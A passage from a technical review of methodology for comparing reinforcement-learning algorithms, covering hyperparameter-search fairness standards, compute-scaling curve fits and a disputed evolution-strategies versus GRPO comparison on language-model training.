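The shared learning rate is a more serious problem. All the methods in the main comparison used 10⁻⁶, although one made 584 updates and another made 50. The simple model of training in the previous section suggests that a much shorter run needs a higher rate. This is consistent with a three-seed pilot, in which taking four optimiser steps on each batch instead of one raised the Monte-Carlo reward's accuracy by 7.7 points and lowered plain GRPO's by 5.9. With each method at its better setting, the deficit at equal tokens was 7.1 points,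 about half the original figure, so the evidence for the reversal is stronger than the evidence for its size.

Results at equal time also depend on the hardware and software. In the main comparison, plain GRPO spent 39% of its time generating answers and most of the rest on updates. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) trained the same model on four A40 chips and found that generation took at least half of the time. The share is higher with longer answers. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 91% for a mathematics model with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites measurements from about 70% to more than 90%. When generation takes up nearly all of the training time, a method saves little time by not training on its continuations, so the Monte-Carlo reward's deficit at equal time would probably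 be closer to its deficit at equal tokens.

The methods might also rank differently on larger models. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared eight training algorithms on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using the same code and data, and found that rankings reversed as model size increased. Four of the six models in the study by Singh and colleagues are Qwen models, and the filter gave no significant gain on either Llama model.

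### Separating speed from the final level

A short budget favours methods that improve quickly, even if they level off early. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, address this by fitting a curve to the whole training run. If R₀ is the pass rate at the start, the pass rate after C GPU-hours is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ).

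A is the final level the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. Two methods can therefore approach the same A at different speeds, or one can rise more slowly but end higher.

Batch size is an example of the second case. For an eight-billion-parameter model, Khatri and colleagues fitted A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 with 768 answers per batch. With 2,048 answers per batch, they fitted A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909. The table shows the formula's results for these values, assuming for illustration that both runs start at a pass rate of 30%.

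| GPU-hours | Smaller batch | Larger batch |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 51.8% | 35.3% |
| 16,000 | 60.1% | 52.7% |
| 50,000 | 60.9% | 62.1% |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 63.7% |

A comparison at 16,000 GPU-hours would put the smaller batch 7.4 points ahead, although the larger one eventually overtakes it. Raising the limit on answer length also slowed progress at first but led to a higher final level.

#### How the researchers fitted the curves

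Khatri and colleagues tested the model every 100 updates on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 answers per problem. They usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when progress was less regular. They then tried many combinations of A and C_mid, found the best B for each, and kept the curve with the smallest squared error.

To check the method, they fitted the curve to the first part of a run and compared its forecast with the rest. In the longest run, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted performance up to 100,000. They also ran one configuration three times. The fitted A varied by at most 0.015 either way, so they treat differences within 0.02 as noise. Three runs give only a rough estimate of that margin.

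#### What changes the final level

Some hyperparameters affect A itself. With DAPO's objective, raising the upper clipping limit increased the final level up to a point and then lowered it. A baseline with a poor clipping limit would level off too low however long it ran, so a larger exploration budget can't remove this hyperparameter artefact.

Software details can matter just as much. The program that generates answers and the one that trains the model calculate slightly different token probabilities. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Without this fix, a method that is more sensitive to the mismatch could appear to have an inherently lower limit.

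The effect of one component also depends on the others. In the initial experiments, DAPO's objective reached a much lower final level than CISPO, an alternative that limits each token's weight without cutting off its learning signal. Khatri and colleagues then combined their best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL. Switching its objective from CISPO back to DAPO's left the final level about the same and mainly made training less efficient. The large difference in the first comparison therefore came from the combination of settings, not from DAPO's objective alone.

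#### When a fitted final level is reliable

A run has to be long enough to show where it is levelling off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that most training runs stop well before that point. It fitted both the S-shaped curve and one that rises with the logarithm of compute, and both matched the observed range almost perfectly. The logarithmic curve never levels off, so a good fit to early data can't establish where the final level is, or even whether there is one. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the observed compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning.

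Other researchers have met the same difficulty. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), only the runs of the smallest model, with 20 million parameters, had enough data to determine the S-shaped curve. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) uses its fitted curves to supplement long runs rather than replace them, since nobody can observe the true final level.

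The longer runs are more informative about the prompt filter than a fitted limit would be. With the strict verifier, the filter's lead fell from 1.9 points at the usual token budget to 0.5 at twice that budget, which suggests that the filter mainly speeds up learning. The Monte-Carlo reward with one continuation per cut needed on average 25% more time than plain GRPO to reach the same accuracy, and its runs ended too soon to determine whether it would eventually overtake GRPO. Testing that would require training both methods until their curves flatten, with a learning rate suited to each.

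## What counts as a fair hyperparameter search

To compare each method at settings that suit it, researchers have to search for those settings, and they disagree about how much searching each method should get. Different standards of fairness can produce different winners from the same results.

Suppose algorithms A and B each have one hyperparameter, a learning rate, and we know their exact scores on two tasks.

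| | Low rate | Middle rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, task 1 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| A, task 2 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| B, task 1 | 10 | 40 | 90 |
| B, task 2 | 90 | 40 | 10 |

The next table applies several standards to these scores and averages over the two tasks.

| Standard | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| The middle rate for both | 60 | 40 |
| B's best rate on each task, used for both | 50 | 90 |
| Three trials each per task, which find each method's best | 60 | 90 |
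| Equal tuning compute, if B's runs take three times as long | 60 | 46.7 |
| One rate for both tasks | 60 | 50 |
| A random rate, with no tuning | 50 | 46.7 |

In the equal-compute row, A gets three trials per task and B gets one, at a random learning rate. B can reach 90 only if it is tuned separately on each task, while A reaches its maximum of 60 on both tasks with the same learning rate.

### Sharing one set of settings

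The simplest standard is to give every method the same settings. This needs the least compute, and when two methods differ in one component, it isolates the effect of that component. Korkmaz used it to compare versions of DQN at 100,000 interactions. Patterson and colleagues also accept default settings for comparing two code libraries as a practitioner would find them, though this compares the libraries rather than the algorithms they implement.

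Using shared settings can be unfair because a new component can change which settings work. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White note that an earlier study compared several modifications of PPO without tuning any of them. When they tuned the modifications, the relative performance changed significantly. Tuning every variant takes far more compute and lets the researcher's choice of ranges influence the result, which is a reason to begin with shared settings, but a close result would still need tuning to confirm it.

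A more cautious version of this standard is to tune the baseline and then run the new method with the same settings. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* did much the same with published settings. Patterson and colleagues favour this approach because designers know their own algorithm best and have usually spent months adjusting it. They would rather give the baseline a small advantage than risk an exaggerated claim. If the new method still wins, its true lead is probably larger, although they warn against guessing by how much.

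A loss under this standard is much less informative. B loses by 20 points with A's learning rates, but it would win by 30 if each algorithm used its own. Rejecting new methods on this basis would throw away good ones. The handicap is therefore more useful for supporting a claim of superiority than for deciding which ideas to pursue.

### Equal numbers of trials

Patterson and colleagues say that, at a minimum, every algorithm must get the same number of configurations. For example, a researcher might try six values for an algorithm with one hyperparameter, and a three-by-two grid of values for an algorithm with two. With an automated search, the number of iterations, the training steps and the seeds per configuration should also match. This standard is easy to check, and it stops an author's algorithm from winning only because its search was longer.

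The main objection to giving each algorithm the same number of trials is that those trials cover a small search space much better than a large one. Suppose algorithm C has two hyperparameters and D has six, and each gets 50 trials. A full grid with seven values for each of C's hyperparameters takes 49 trials. A full grid with only two values for each of D's takes 64, which exceeds the budget.

Random search has the same problem. Suppose a third of each hyperparameter's range works well, and a configuration succeeds only if every value falls in that third. A random trial then succeeds with probability 1/9 for C and 1/729 for D. In 50 trials, C has a 99.7% chance of at least one success and D has a 6.6% chance. D would need about 4,300 trials to match C.

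D's designer could call this unfair, since the experiment may not show how well D can perform. Good settings are also a discovery that others can reuse. If one laboratory runs 4,300 trials to find settings that work on many tasks, later users don't need to repeat the search.

On the other hand, anyone who wants to use D on an unfamiliar task may face the same search, so its difficulty is a disadvantage. Extra hyperparameters also give a search more ways to fit the algorithm to the test tasks, and giving D more trials would reward its designer for adding them. Giving each algorithm 50 trials is a fair test of which is better for someone who can run 50 trials, but a poor test of which can reach the higher score.

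The number of hyperparameters is only a rough guide to how hard a search is. Adkins and colleagues count 16 for DQN and 25 for Rainbow, excluding those that define the network, but researchers usually leave many of them at inherited values. If only two of D's six hyperparameters affected its score, random search would find a good configuration for D as easily as for C.

### Equal tuning compute

The same number of trials can require very different amounts of computation. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, compared two versions of DQN with two simpler algorithms that use tile coding, which represents a situation by its position in several overlapping grids. They tried 48 configurations of each DQN version at 20 minutes per run, and 72 of each tile-coding algorithm at two minutes per run. One pass through the configurations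 took 16 hours for a DQN version and 2.4 hours for a tile-coding algorithm.

The tile-coding algorithms were given more trials in the search, but the DQN versions were given more compute. Equal compute would have allowed 480 configurations for each tile-coding algorithm. Cooper and colleagues use a similar standard, defining the tuning budget as time, which suits a reader who has to pay for the compute.

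One objection to giving each algorithm the same tuning time is that time depends on the hardware and the efficiency of the code, as it does when researchers match GPU-hours in training. A slow implementation of a good algorithm would get fewer trials. The result would still be relevant to people using that implementation, since they would also get fewer trials in the same time, but a faster implementation could reverse it. Reporting both the number of trials and the time they took lets readers judge by either standard.

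### What 250 trials each can establish

Simon, Libin and Mees (2025), in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, applied the equal-trials standard to plain PPO and four variants that let the agent use earlier observations. One variant stacks recent observations, and another adds a running record of everything observed so far. The third uses a recurrent network and the fourth a transformer, both neural networks designed for sequences.

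Each algorithm got 250 trials, with configurations chosen by TPE, a model-based search method. A trial could last up to five million steps, but a pruning rule stopped it early if it was doing worse than the median of previous trials. Simon and colleagues then took the configuration with the highest final score for each algorithm and retrained it on five control seeds. They inferred that the remaining differences reflected "algorithm-task fit rather than hyperparameter tuning artifacts".

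The inference needs three further premises:

1. The search ranges were equally good, so that each contained settings close to the algorithm's best.
2. Good settings were equally hard to find within each range.
3. The number of trials was large enough for every algorithm.

The second premise matters unless 250 trials are enough to find nearly the best settings in every range, which is not guaranteed. If a range leaves out the good values, running more trials cannot make up for it.

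The study's search ranges give some reason to doubt the first premise. The highest learning rate tried for plain PPO was 100 times the lowest, while the transformer variant's initial rate ranged only from 0.0002 to 0.00035, and the best value was the lowest tried. Simon and colleagues took most of the transformer's ranges from earlier work, which may have narrowed them sensibly, but a best value at the bottom of the range is a reason to test lower rates.

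Two other values at the edge of their search ranges may matter more. Plain PPO did best with the highest entropy coefficient tried, and this hyperparameter accounted for about half of the variation between its trials. The recurrent variant did best with the largest batch size tried, and batch size accounted for about 35% of the variation between its trials. Extending these two ranges would be a sensible first check.

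The second premise is hard to assess by counting. The searches covered 12 to 15 hyperparameters per algorithm, and the tables of values imply about 19 million to 76 million possible configurations. These totals are fairly similar, but they don't show what share of the configurations worked well. A plot of the best score so far against the number of trials would help test the third premise. If one algorithm's curve were still rising at 250 trials, its search had probably ended too soon. The pruning rule complicates this, because it may have stopped configurations that start slowly but finish well.

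Simon and colleagues supplemented equal trials with fANOVA, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each hyperparameter. The architecture settings together accounted for less than 15% of the variation for both the recurrent and the transformer variants. This suggests that tuning those settings further within the same ranges would make little difference. But most of the variation came from other causes, including the learning settings, and fANOVA can't measure the effect of values that nobody tried.

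The inference is strongest for the comparison between plain PPO and the variant with a running record, which did best in the study. Both had the same 12 hyperparameters and ranges, so differences in the search are less likely to explain the gap between them. For the transformer, the results support the narrower claim that it did worse than the best variant after 250 trials within the ranges searched.

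### Each method at its best

Another standard compares the best performance each algorithm can reach, however much searching that takes. Patterson and colleagues see a use for this when an algorithm is new, because nobody has yet studied its hyperparameters and someone may later find a way to set them automatically. If the algorithm does badly even after extensive tuning, the problem is probably the algorithm itself.

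In most cases, Patterson and colleagues advise against reporting performance at the best settings for each environment, partly because of maximisation bias. Even if fresh seeds remove that bias, users who can't tune the settings won't obtain the reported performance.

A paper that introduces a method to fix a baseline's weakness claims that the new method can solve the problem and that the baseline can't. One working configuration is enough to show the first claim, but the second requires trying a wide range of configurations and finding that all of them fail. Patterson and colleagues conclude that a fair comparison may require much more experimental work on the baseline than on the new method. Giving both algorithms the same number of trials would be too lenient on the author in such a comparison.

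### One setting across many environments

The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning Benchmark, which Patterson and colleagues introduced in 2024, asks whether one configuration of an algorithm can perform well on a whole set of environments. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run every configuration on every environment with a few seeds, such as three.
2. Convert each score to the share of all recorded runs on that environment, across algorithms and configurations, that scored lower.
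3. Choose the configuration with the highest average across the environments.
4. Run that configuration on every environment again, with many more seeds.

Step 2 converts scores in different units, such as points or metres, to a common scale. A run that beats three-quarters of the recorded runs on its environment scores 0.75.

Patterson and colleagues tested the procedure with the two DQN versions and the two tile-coding algorithms on six small control tasks. They ran every configuration 250 times on each task and resampled these runs to simulate 10,000 papers. The overall ranking of the four algorithms was correct in every simulated paper that used the benchmark, even with only three runs per configuration for tuning.

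Papers that tuned separately for each environment often got the ranking wrong.

| Environment | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |

These error rates aren't directly comparable with the benchmark's perfect record, which is for one ranking pooled across six environments, whereas the table covers rankings on single environments. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that, even under their procedure, three tuning runs are too few to draw conclusions about individual environments.

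Requiring one configuration for all tasks also exposed failures that separate tuning had hidden. DeepQ, a DQN version with a different loss function, looked reliable when tuned for each task, but with a single configuration it did worse than random play on Cliff World and Lunar Lander. The ranking of the four algorithms in this example was the same either way.

Patterson and colleagues then used the benchmark to test how DDPG should explore. The algorithm adds noise to its actions, and researchers disagreed about whether noise that is correlated over time works better than independent noise. They found no meaningful difference across 28 simulated control tasks, with 36 configurations and 30 final runs per task. Correlated noise did better on only ten tasks.

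This standard matters little to a practitioner with one task and plenty of compute. The benchmark also chooses a configuration on the same environments it uses for the final test, so it doesn't show how the algorithm would perform in a new environment. Its results suggest that settings transfer poorly. When the simulated papers tuned on two random environments and tested on all six, only about 40% ranked the algorithms correctly with three tuning runs.

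Patterson and colleagues also acknowledge that a laboratory with more compute can still gain an advantage by tuning repeatedly. In their own comparison, they tried 50% more configurations for the two tile-coding algorithms than for the DQN versions, and the tile-coding algorithms took the top two places. Choosing a single configuration limits the benefit of extra trials but doesn't remove it, so the benchmark also needs a rule about the size of the search.

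### Measuring how much a score depends on tuning

Adkins and colleagues built on the cross-environment idea by measuring what an algorithm loses when one configuration has to serve every environment. Let Γ(e, h) be its average score on environment e with configuration h, rescaled so that the 5th percentile of scores on that environment is 0 and the 95th is 1. For a set of n environments, the algorithm's hyperparameter sensitivity is

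Φ = (1/n) Σₑ maxₕ Γ(e, h) − maxₕ (1/n) Σₑ Γ(e, h).

The first term is the average score after tuning separately on each environment, and the second is the average for the best single configuration. Without the rescaling, sensitivity in the opening example is 60 − 60 = 0 for A and 90 − 50 = 40 for B.

They applied the measure to PPO and six versions that normalise some part of its calculations, a change researchers had expected to make tuning easier. Each algorithm had 625 configurations, from five values of each of four hyperparameters. They ran each configuration 200 times on each of five simulated robots, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs. None of the six versions both raised the tuned score and lowered sensitivity.

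All three ways of normalising the advantages raised both the tuned score and sensitivity. For the two that divide the advantages by the spread between high and low returns, sensitivity rose by more than the tuned score. By the definition of Φ, the score of the best single configuration equals the tuned score minus the sensitivity, so that score must have fallen below plain PPO's. These two versions therefore beat plain PPO if researchers tune for each robot, but lose to it if they have to choose one configuration for all five. The third version, which subtracts the mean advantage of each batch and divides by the standard deviation, beat plain PPO by both standards.

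A high Φ can mean that an algorithm needs careful tuning of one hyperparameter or of many, so Adkins and colleagues define a second measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality. This is the smallest number of hyperparameters one must tune for each environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score, with the rest left at their values in the best single configuration. Some versions of PPO gained little from tuning more than three hyperparameters, while others kept improving almost linearly. The ranking of plain PPO and one normalised version changed with the number tuned.

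Effective dimensionality bears on the dispute over equal trials. If an algorithm has six hyperparameters but an effective dimensionality of two, most of its extra search space is unnecessary because a researcher can fix four of the hyperparameters. But discovering this requires a large sweep, and the result may not hold for other environments.

Both measures depend on the environments, the spacing of the values tried and the method of rescaling. An author could make an algorithm look less sensitive by adding easy environments where every configuration does well. Noise can make it look more sensitive, because choosing the best configuration separately for each environment benefits more from luck than choosing the one with the best average. The 200 runs per configuration kept this bias small, but a study with three seeds could report considerable sensitivity for an algorithm that has none.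 The versions mostly kept their positions relative to plain PPO when each robot was left out in turn, although all five robots pose fairly similar tasks.

### Tuning as part of the algorithm

Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, reject the usual practice of tuning hyperparameters and then reporting the performance of the best setting. They want to know which algorithms work well across many environments with little or no tuning for each one. Results that leave out the data used for tuning can't show this, because an algorithm that needs a long search may appear better than one that works without it.

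In the extreme case, an algorithm could treat every weight of its policy as a hyperparameter. A search that found the right values would already have found the best policy, so the algorithm would appear to solve the task at once, even though the search had done all the learning. Ordinary tuning also does some of the learning, for example when it finds how much exploration a task needs.

Jordan and colleagues evaluate only complete algorithms. An algorithm is complete on an environment if its only required input is basic information about that environment, such as the number of actions. A simple way to make PPO complete would be to specify a probability distribution over its hyperparameters and draw new values for every run. Its score would be the average over all draws, including the bad ones. The confidence interval would also include the variation due to hyperparameters, which testing one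 chosen configuration leaves out.

A complete algorithm may tune itself, as long as it does so within the run's fixed time and passes nothing on to later runs. In a million-step run, for example, it could try four learning rates for 50,000 steps each and use the best one for the remaining 800,000. A longer search leaves the algorithm less time to learn.

Adkins and colleagues object that people don't choose hyperparameters by drawing them at random. Patterson and colleagues add in their benchmark paper that the method needs a sensible distribution. The distribution can decide the result. In the opening example, removing the middle learning rate from B's distribution would raise B's average from 46.7 to 50, level with A.

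Jordan and colleagues treat the distribution from which hyperparameters are drawn as part of the algorithm. In their view, if random draws often fail, nobody yet knows how to set the hyperparameters automatically, and a better distribution would be a research contribution. This is a good reply as long as the author fixes the distribution before seeing the test environments. Otherwise, the author can tune the distribution and leave that effort out of the score. Jackson and colleagues guard against this by requiring a fixed sampling range for each offline method.

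The choice of environments can also favour an algorithm, for example when a test suite contains many variants of one task. Jordan and colleagues address this by using a two-player game to set the weights in the overall score. One player chooses an algorithm to maximise that score, and the other chooses the environment and the reference algorithm used to rescale results to minimise it. This prevents an algorithm from rising in the ranking merely because the kind of task it does well on appears often.

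### When tuning over a whole lifetime is impossible

All of these standards except Jordan and colleagues' allow researchers to train an agent, look at the result and start again with other settings. In continual learning, an agent keeps learning for as long as it operates, and its environment may change. An agent that has to operate in the world cannot run through its whole lifetime beforehand to test settings. Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that tuning over the agent's entire lifetime is inappropriate in continual learning. Researchers commonly tune this way on Atari, testing each configuration for 200 million frames and then reporting the best one's performance over the same number of frames.

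*K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, proposes that researchers use only k percent of an experiment's data for tuning. If k is 1 and the agent's lifetime is ten million steps, they would choose the hyperparameters using 100,000 steps and then have to keep them. A learning rate that gives quick early progress may be a poor choice for the rest of the lifetime.

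Mesbahi and colleagues tested DQN and SAC on several continuing and changing tasks. All the algorithms did equally well when tuned over the agent's whole lifetime, but algorithms designed for continual learning outperformed the standard ones when tuning was limited to a fraction of that lifetime. Many of the continual-learning algorithms try to preserve plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning new things. A researcher who relied on lifetime tuning would have concluded that these designs were unnecessary.

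Cha and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, found a related problem outside reinforcement learning, in image-style classification tasks where new classes arrive over time. They tuned algorithms on one dataset and tested them on another with the same structure. Across more than 8,000 experiments, most of the leading algorithms failed to reproduce their reported performance.

Lifetime tuning remains legitimate when the goal is to solve a simulated task, since a researcher can restart a simulator as often as needed. Patterson and colleagues allow this exception but say that the search then counts as part of the algorithm and the compute it uses. Most deployed systems also stop learning once training ends, so the objection to lifetime tuning applies to fewer comparisons. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that stopping is a mistake, because a deployed agent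 that can't behave optimally but still receives a reward signal faces a continual learning problem and should keep adapting. Anyone who accepts that argument has a reason to limit tuning in many more comparisons.

### What a paper should disclose

Patterson and colleagues say in their guide that no precise procedure can make an experiment perfectly fair. They ask researchers to be as fair as they can and to make choices they can justify. Readers can judge those choices only if the paper reports them. Missing details hindered Patterson and colleagues' own attempt to reproduce a well-known result.

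The original paper introduced SAC and compared it with DDPG. Patterson and colleagues repeated the comparison on HalfCheetah, following the paper's procedure but using 30 runs instead of five. SAC's average was lower than the published one, and its scores varied more. The paper didn't give the exact hyperparameters for DDPG, although the code repository contained some hints. There were two available versions of the code that connects an algorithm to the environment, and one had a possible bug that may have put DDPG at a serious disadvantage. Patterson and colleagues couldn't tell which version the original experiment had used for DDPG. SAC's code also contained choices that the paper left out, such as regularisation of some policies.

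A paper that compares algorithms should therefore report the following for the baselines as well as for its own method.

| What to report | What readers can then check |
|---|---|
| The claim and the standard of fairness behind it | Whether the search suits the claim |
| Every range and fixed value, with its source | Whether one method had better ranges |
| The search method, number of trials, and steps and seeds per trial | Whether one method had a larger search |
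| The compute used to tune each method | Whether equal trials had unequal costs |
| The scores of all trials | Whether the search had levelled off, and how the ranking changes with fewer trials |
| The chosen configurations | Whether any value lies at the edge of its range |
| The environments and seeds used for tuning and for testing | Whether luck in selection raised the final score |
| The exact code for the algorithms and environments | Whether someone else can repeat the runs |

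The number of trials should include failed runs, abandoned runs and any informal tuning before the main search. An author who tries 200 configurations while developing a method and then runs a formal search of 50 for each algorithm has not given the baseline an equal chance, because the early trials probably influenced the new method's ranges and defaults. Few researchers count these early trials exactly, but even a rough estimate would show readers how unequal the searches were.

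## A disputed comparison: evolution strategies and GRPO

In September 2025, researchers reported that evolution strategies (ES), a much older method than GRPO, outperformed GRPO at training language models. Later studies found different rankings, in some cases on the same task with the same models. One explanation is that the original GRPO baseline was badly tuned, and the papers give enough detail to test much of this explanation.

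The shared task is Countdown, in which a model has to combine a few given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. For example, given 41, 49 and 73 and a target of 17, it could answer 49 − (73 − 41).

### How evolution strategies work

GRPO tries different answers from one model, whereas ES tries different versions of the model. Each ES iteration has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the model and add random noise to every weight in each copy. The noise scale, σ, sets the size of the changes.
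2. Have every copy answer the same batch of questions, and average each copy's rewards to get its score Rᵢ.
3. Convert the scores to z-scores, zᵢ, with the formula GRPO uses for advantages, but taking the mean and standard deviation across the copies.
4. Move the original weights θ towards the better copies and away from the worse ones:

θ ← θ + (α/N) Σᵢ zᵢεᵢ.

Here εᵢ is copy i's noise before scaling by σ, and α is the learning rate. Suppose a model has a single weight, and four copies with noise of 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5 score 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Their z-scores are 1.26, −1.26, 0.63 and −0.63, so the weight rises by 0.79α.

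ES needs no gradients, so it uses little more memory than running the model. It compares the copies' scores on the whole batch, so it gets a signal unless all the copies tie, whereas GRPO gets none from any zero-variance group. Each copy's noise also stays fixed while the copy writes an answer, much as Osband and colleagues' agent follows one estimate throughout an episode.

Most of the movement in an ES run is random. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, calculated how far the weights would drift if changing them had no effect on reward. For a model with d weights, the expected squared distance after T iterations is α²Td/N. With the paper's settings and a four-billion-parameter model, this gives a distance of about 87 after 100 iterations. The measured distance was 87.3, while GRPO moved the same model by 1.0. ES still learned the task because the small part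 of its movement that affected reward was enough.

### The original claim and its revised baselines

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on Countdown. They used the same ES configuration for every model, with 30 copies, a noise scale of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.0005. They trained each model for 500 iterations on 200 problems and tested it on 2,000 others. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies for far smaller models.

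For GRPO, they tried group sizes of 8 and 30. For each model, they also tried the four combinations of two learning rates (10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵) and two strengths of the penalty for moving away from the original model. All methods sampled the same total number of answers, and ES had the highest accuracy on every model.

This GRPO baseline ran on GRPO-Zero, a small open-source implementation. In February 2026, Qiu and colleagues published a revision that added GRPO and Dr. GRPO baselines from verl, a widely used training library. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation. The table gives Countdown accuracy for two models.

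| Model | ES | GRPO, original code | GRPO and Dr. GRPO, verl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.4% | 0.5% | 13.0–13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.3% | 14.8% | 27.8–31.0% |

With the better verl baseline, ES's lead fell from 13.9 points to 0.9 on the smaller model and from 22.5 to 6.3 on the larger. The revised abstract drops an earlier claim about sample efficiency, but still says ES outperforms established reinforcement-learning implementations.

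The revision also compares ES with models that other groups had trained on mathematics using reinforcement learning. The three ES checkpoints average between 45.6% and 48.3% across the five benchmarks, compared with 45.1% for a GRPO model and 49.6% for a Dr. GRPO model. Qiu and colleagues chose the ES checkpoints partly by their scores on these benchmarks, which probably raises ES's averages slightly. They describe ES as competitive in this comparison, a more modest claim than they make for Countdown.

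### Two studies with different results

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues published their comparison in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (January 2026). They took the ES code and settings from Qiu and colleagues but ran GRPO in verl. They trained on 200 problems per task, with 30 model copies for ES and 30 answers per problem for GRPO, and reported each run's peak validation accuracy.

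| Task | Qwen2.5-1.5B, ES | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | Llama-3.2-1B, ES | Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 53.0% | 56.4% | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| GSM8K | 77.4% | 80.4% | 55.2% | 53.8% |
| MATH | 59.1% | 63.2% | 32.2% | 35.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 15.2% | 18.2% | 5.6% | 5.9% |

GRPO wins seven of the eight comparisons. Abdi and colleagues write that ES comes within three to four points of GRPO, but on Countdown with the Llama model it is 22.4 points behind. They suggest that differences in GRPO implementation, hyperparameters or evaluation might explain why their ranking differs from the original.

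The Llama result is especially informative because ES scored similarly in the two studies. Qiu and colleagues' training curves for this model, including those for verl, all fit on an axis that ends at about 17%, close to the 15.2% that Abdi and colleagues found for ES. Only GRPO's score differed greatly between the studies, which suggests that the earlier GRPO runs were well below what the algorithm could achieve.

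Both methods improved on Qwen2.5-1.5B. ES rose from 37.3% to 53.0% with the same number of copies, noise scale and learning rate. Abdi and colleagues had changed the number format of the weights and added Qwen's standard chat template to the prompts, which they say raised accuracy on this task. GRPO's scores on the same model and task range from 14.8% to 56.4% across the two papers, a far larger difference than any between ES and GRPO within either paper.

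In the third study, first released in April 2026, Hoy and colleagues used a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and tuned both methods. The table gives accuracy after training on each task separately.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | ES, 100 iterations | ES, 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
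| Reading comprehension | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

ES leads GRPO on three of the four tasks after 100 iterations and on all four after 300. Its lead on Countdown after 100 iterations is 0.6 points, far smaller than the gaps in the original paper.

### How wide the sweeps were

The original grid had only two values for each GRPO hyperparameter, so the best value was always at the edge of its range. The higher learning rate worked better for four of the seven models and the lower one for the other three. The rates differ by a factor of ten, and nobody tried a value between or beyond them.

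Qiu and colleagues did no such search for the newer baselines. They ran verl with its default settings for mathematics, including a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. They write on their ICML 2026 poster that each reinforcement-learning experiment had its own grid search, but their revised appendix describes one only for the older code.

It is less clear how much tuning ES received. Its use of one configuration for seven models counts in its favour, since GRPO got a separate search for each model and still lost. But the researchers don't report in the appendix how many configurations they tried before choosing that one, and an informal search would also count towards ES's tuning budget.

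Abdi and colleagues used hyperparameters that they say were previously found to be optimal. They report no sweep for either method and don't give GRPO's learning rate. ES may therefore have been the badly tuned method in their comparison, particularly on the Llama model.

Hoy and colleagues tried four learning rates for GRPO, from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, and chose 10⁻⁵, which has a tested value on either side. For ES they tried noise scales of 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.0015, always setting the learning rate to half the noise scale rather than varying the two separately. They chose the largest noise scale, so a wider search might improve ES further.

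### How many answers and how much compute

An ES iteration in which 30 copies of the model each answer 200 problems generates 6,000 answers. Qiu and colleagues ran ES for 500 iterations, or three million answers, and allowed GRPO the same total. Hoy and colleagues gave the two methods very different totals. GRPO made 80 updates with about 63 problems each and eight answers per problem, or 40,320 answers. ES generated 600,000 answers in 100 iterations and 1.8 million in 300, about 15 and 45 times as many as GRPO.

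ES uses less computation per answer than GRPO because it never computes gradients. Hoy and colleagues estimate that a GRPO answer takes four times as much computation as an ES answer of the same length. The table applies that estimate to all three studies.

| | Qiu and colleagues | Abdi and colleagues | Hoy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO configurations compared | 4 per model in the original code, none in verl | None reported | 4 |
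| ES configurations compared | None reported for Countdown | None reported | 3 |
| Answers per ES update | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Answers per GRPO batch | 1,024 or 8,192 in verl | 6,000 | About 504 |
| Total answers | 3 million each | Not reported | ES 15 or 45 times as many |
| ES's computation relative to GRPO's | About a quarter | About a quarter per iteration | 3.7 or 11 times |

(Qiu and colleagues give verl's batch size as 1,024 without saying whether this counts problems or answers. GRPO therefore processed either about 2,930 batches or about 366, which matters when the learning rate is fixed.)

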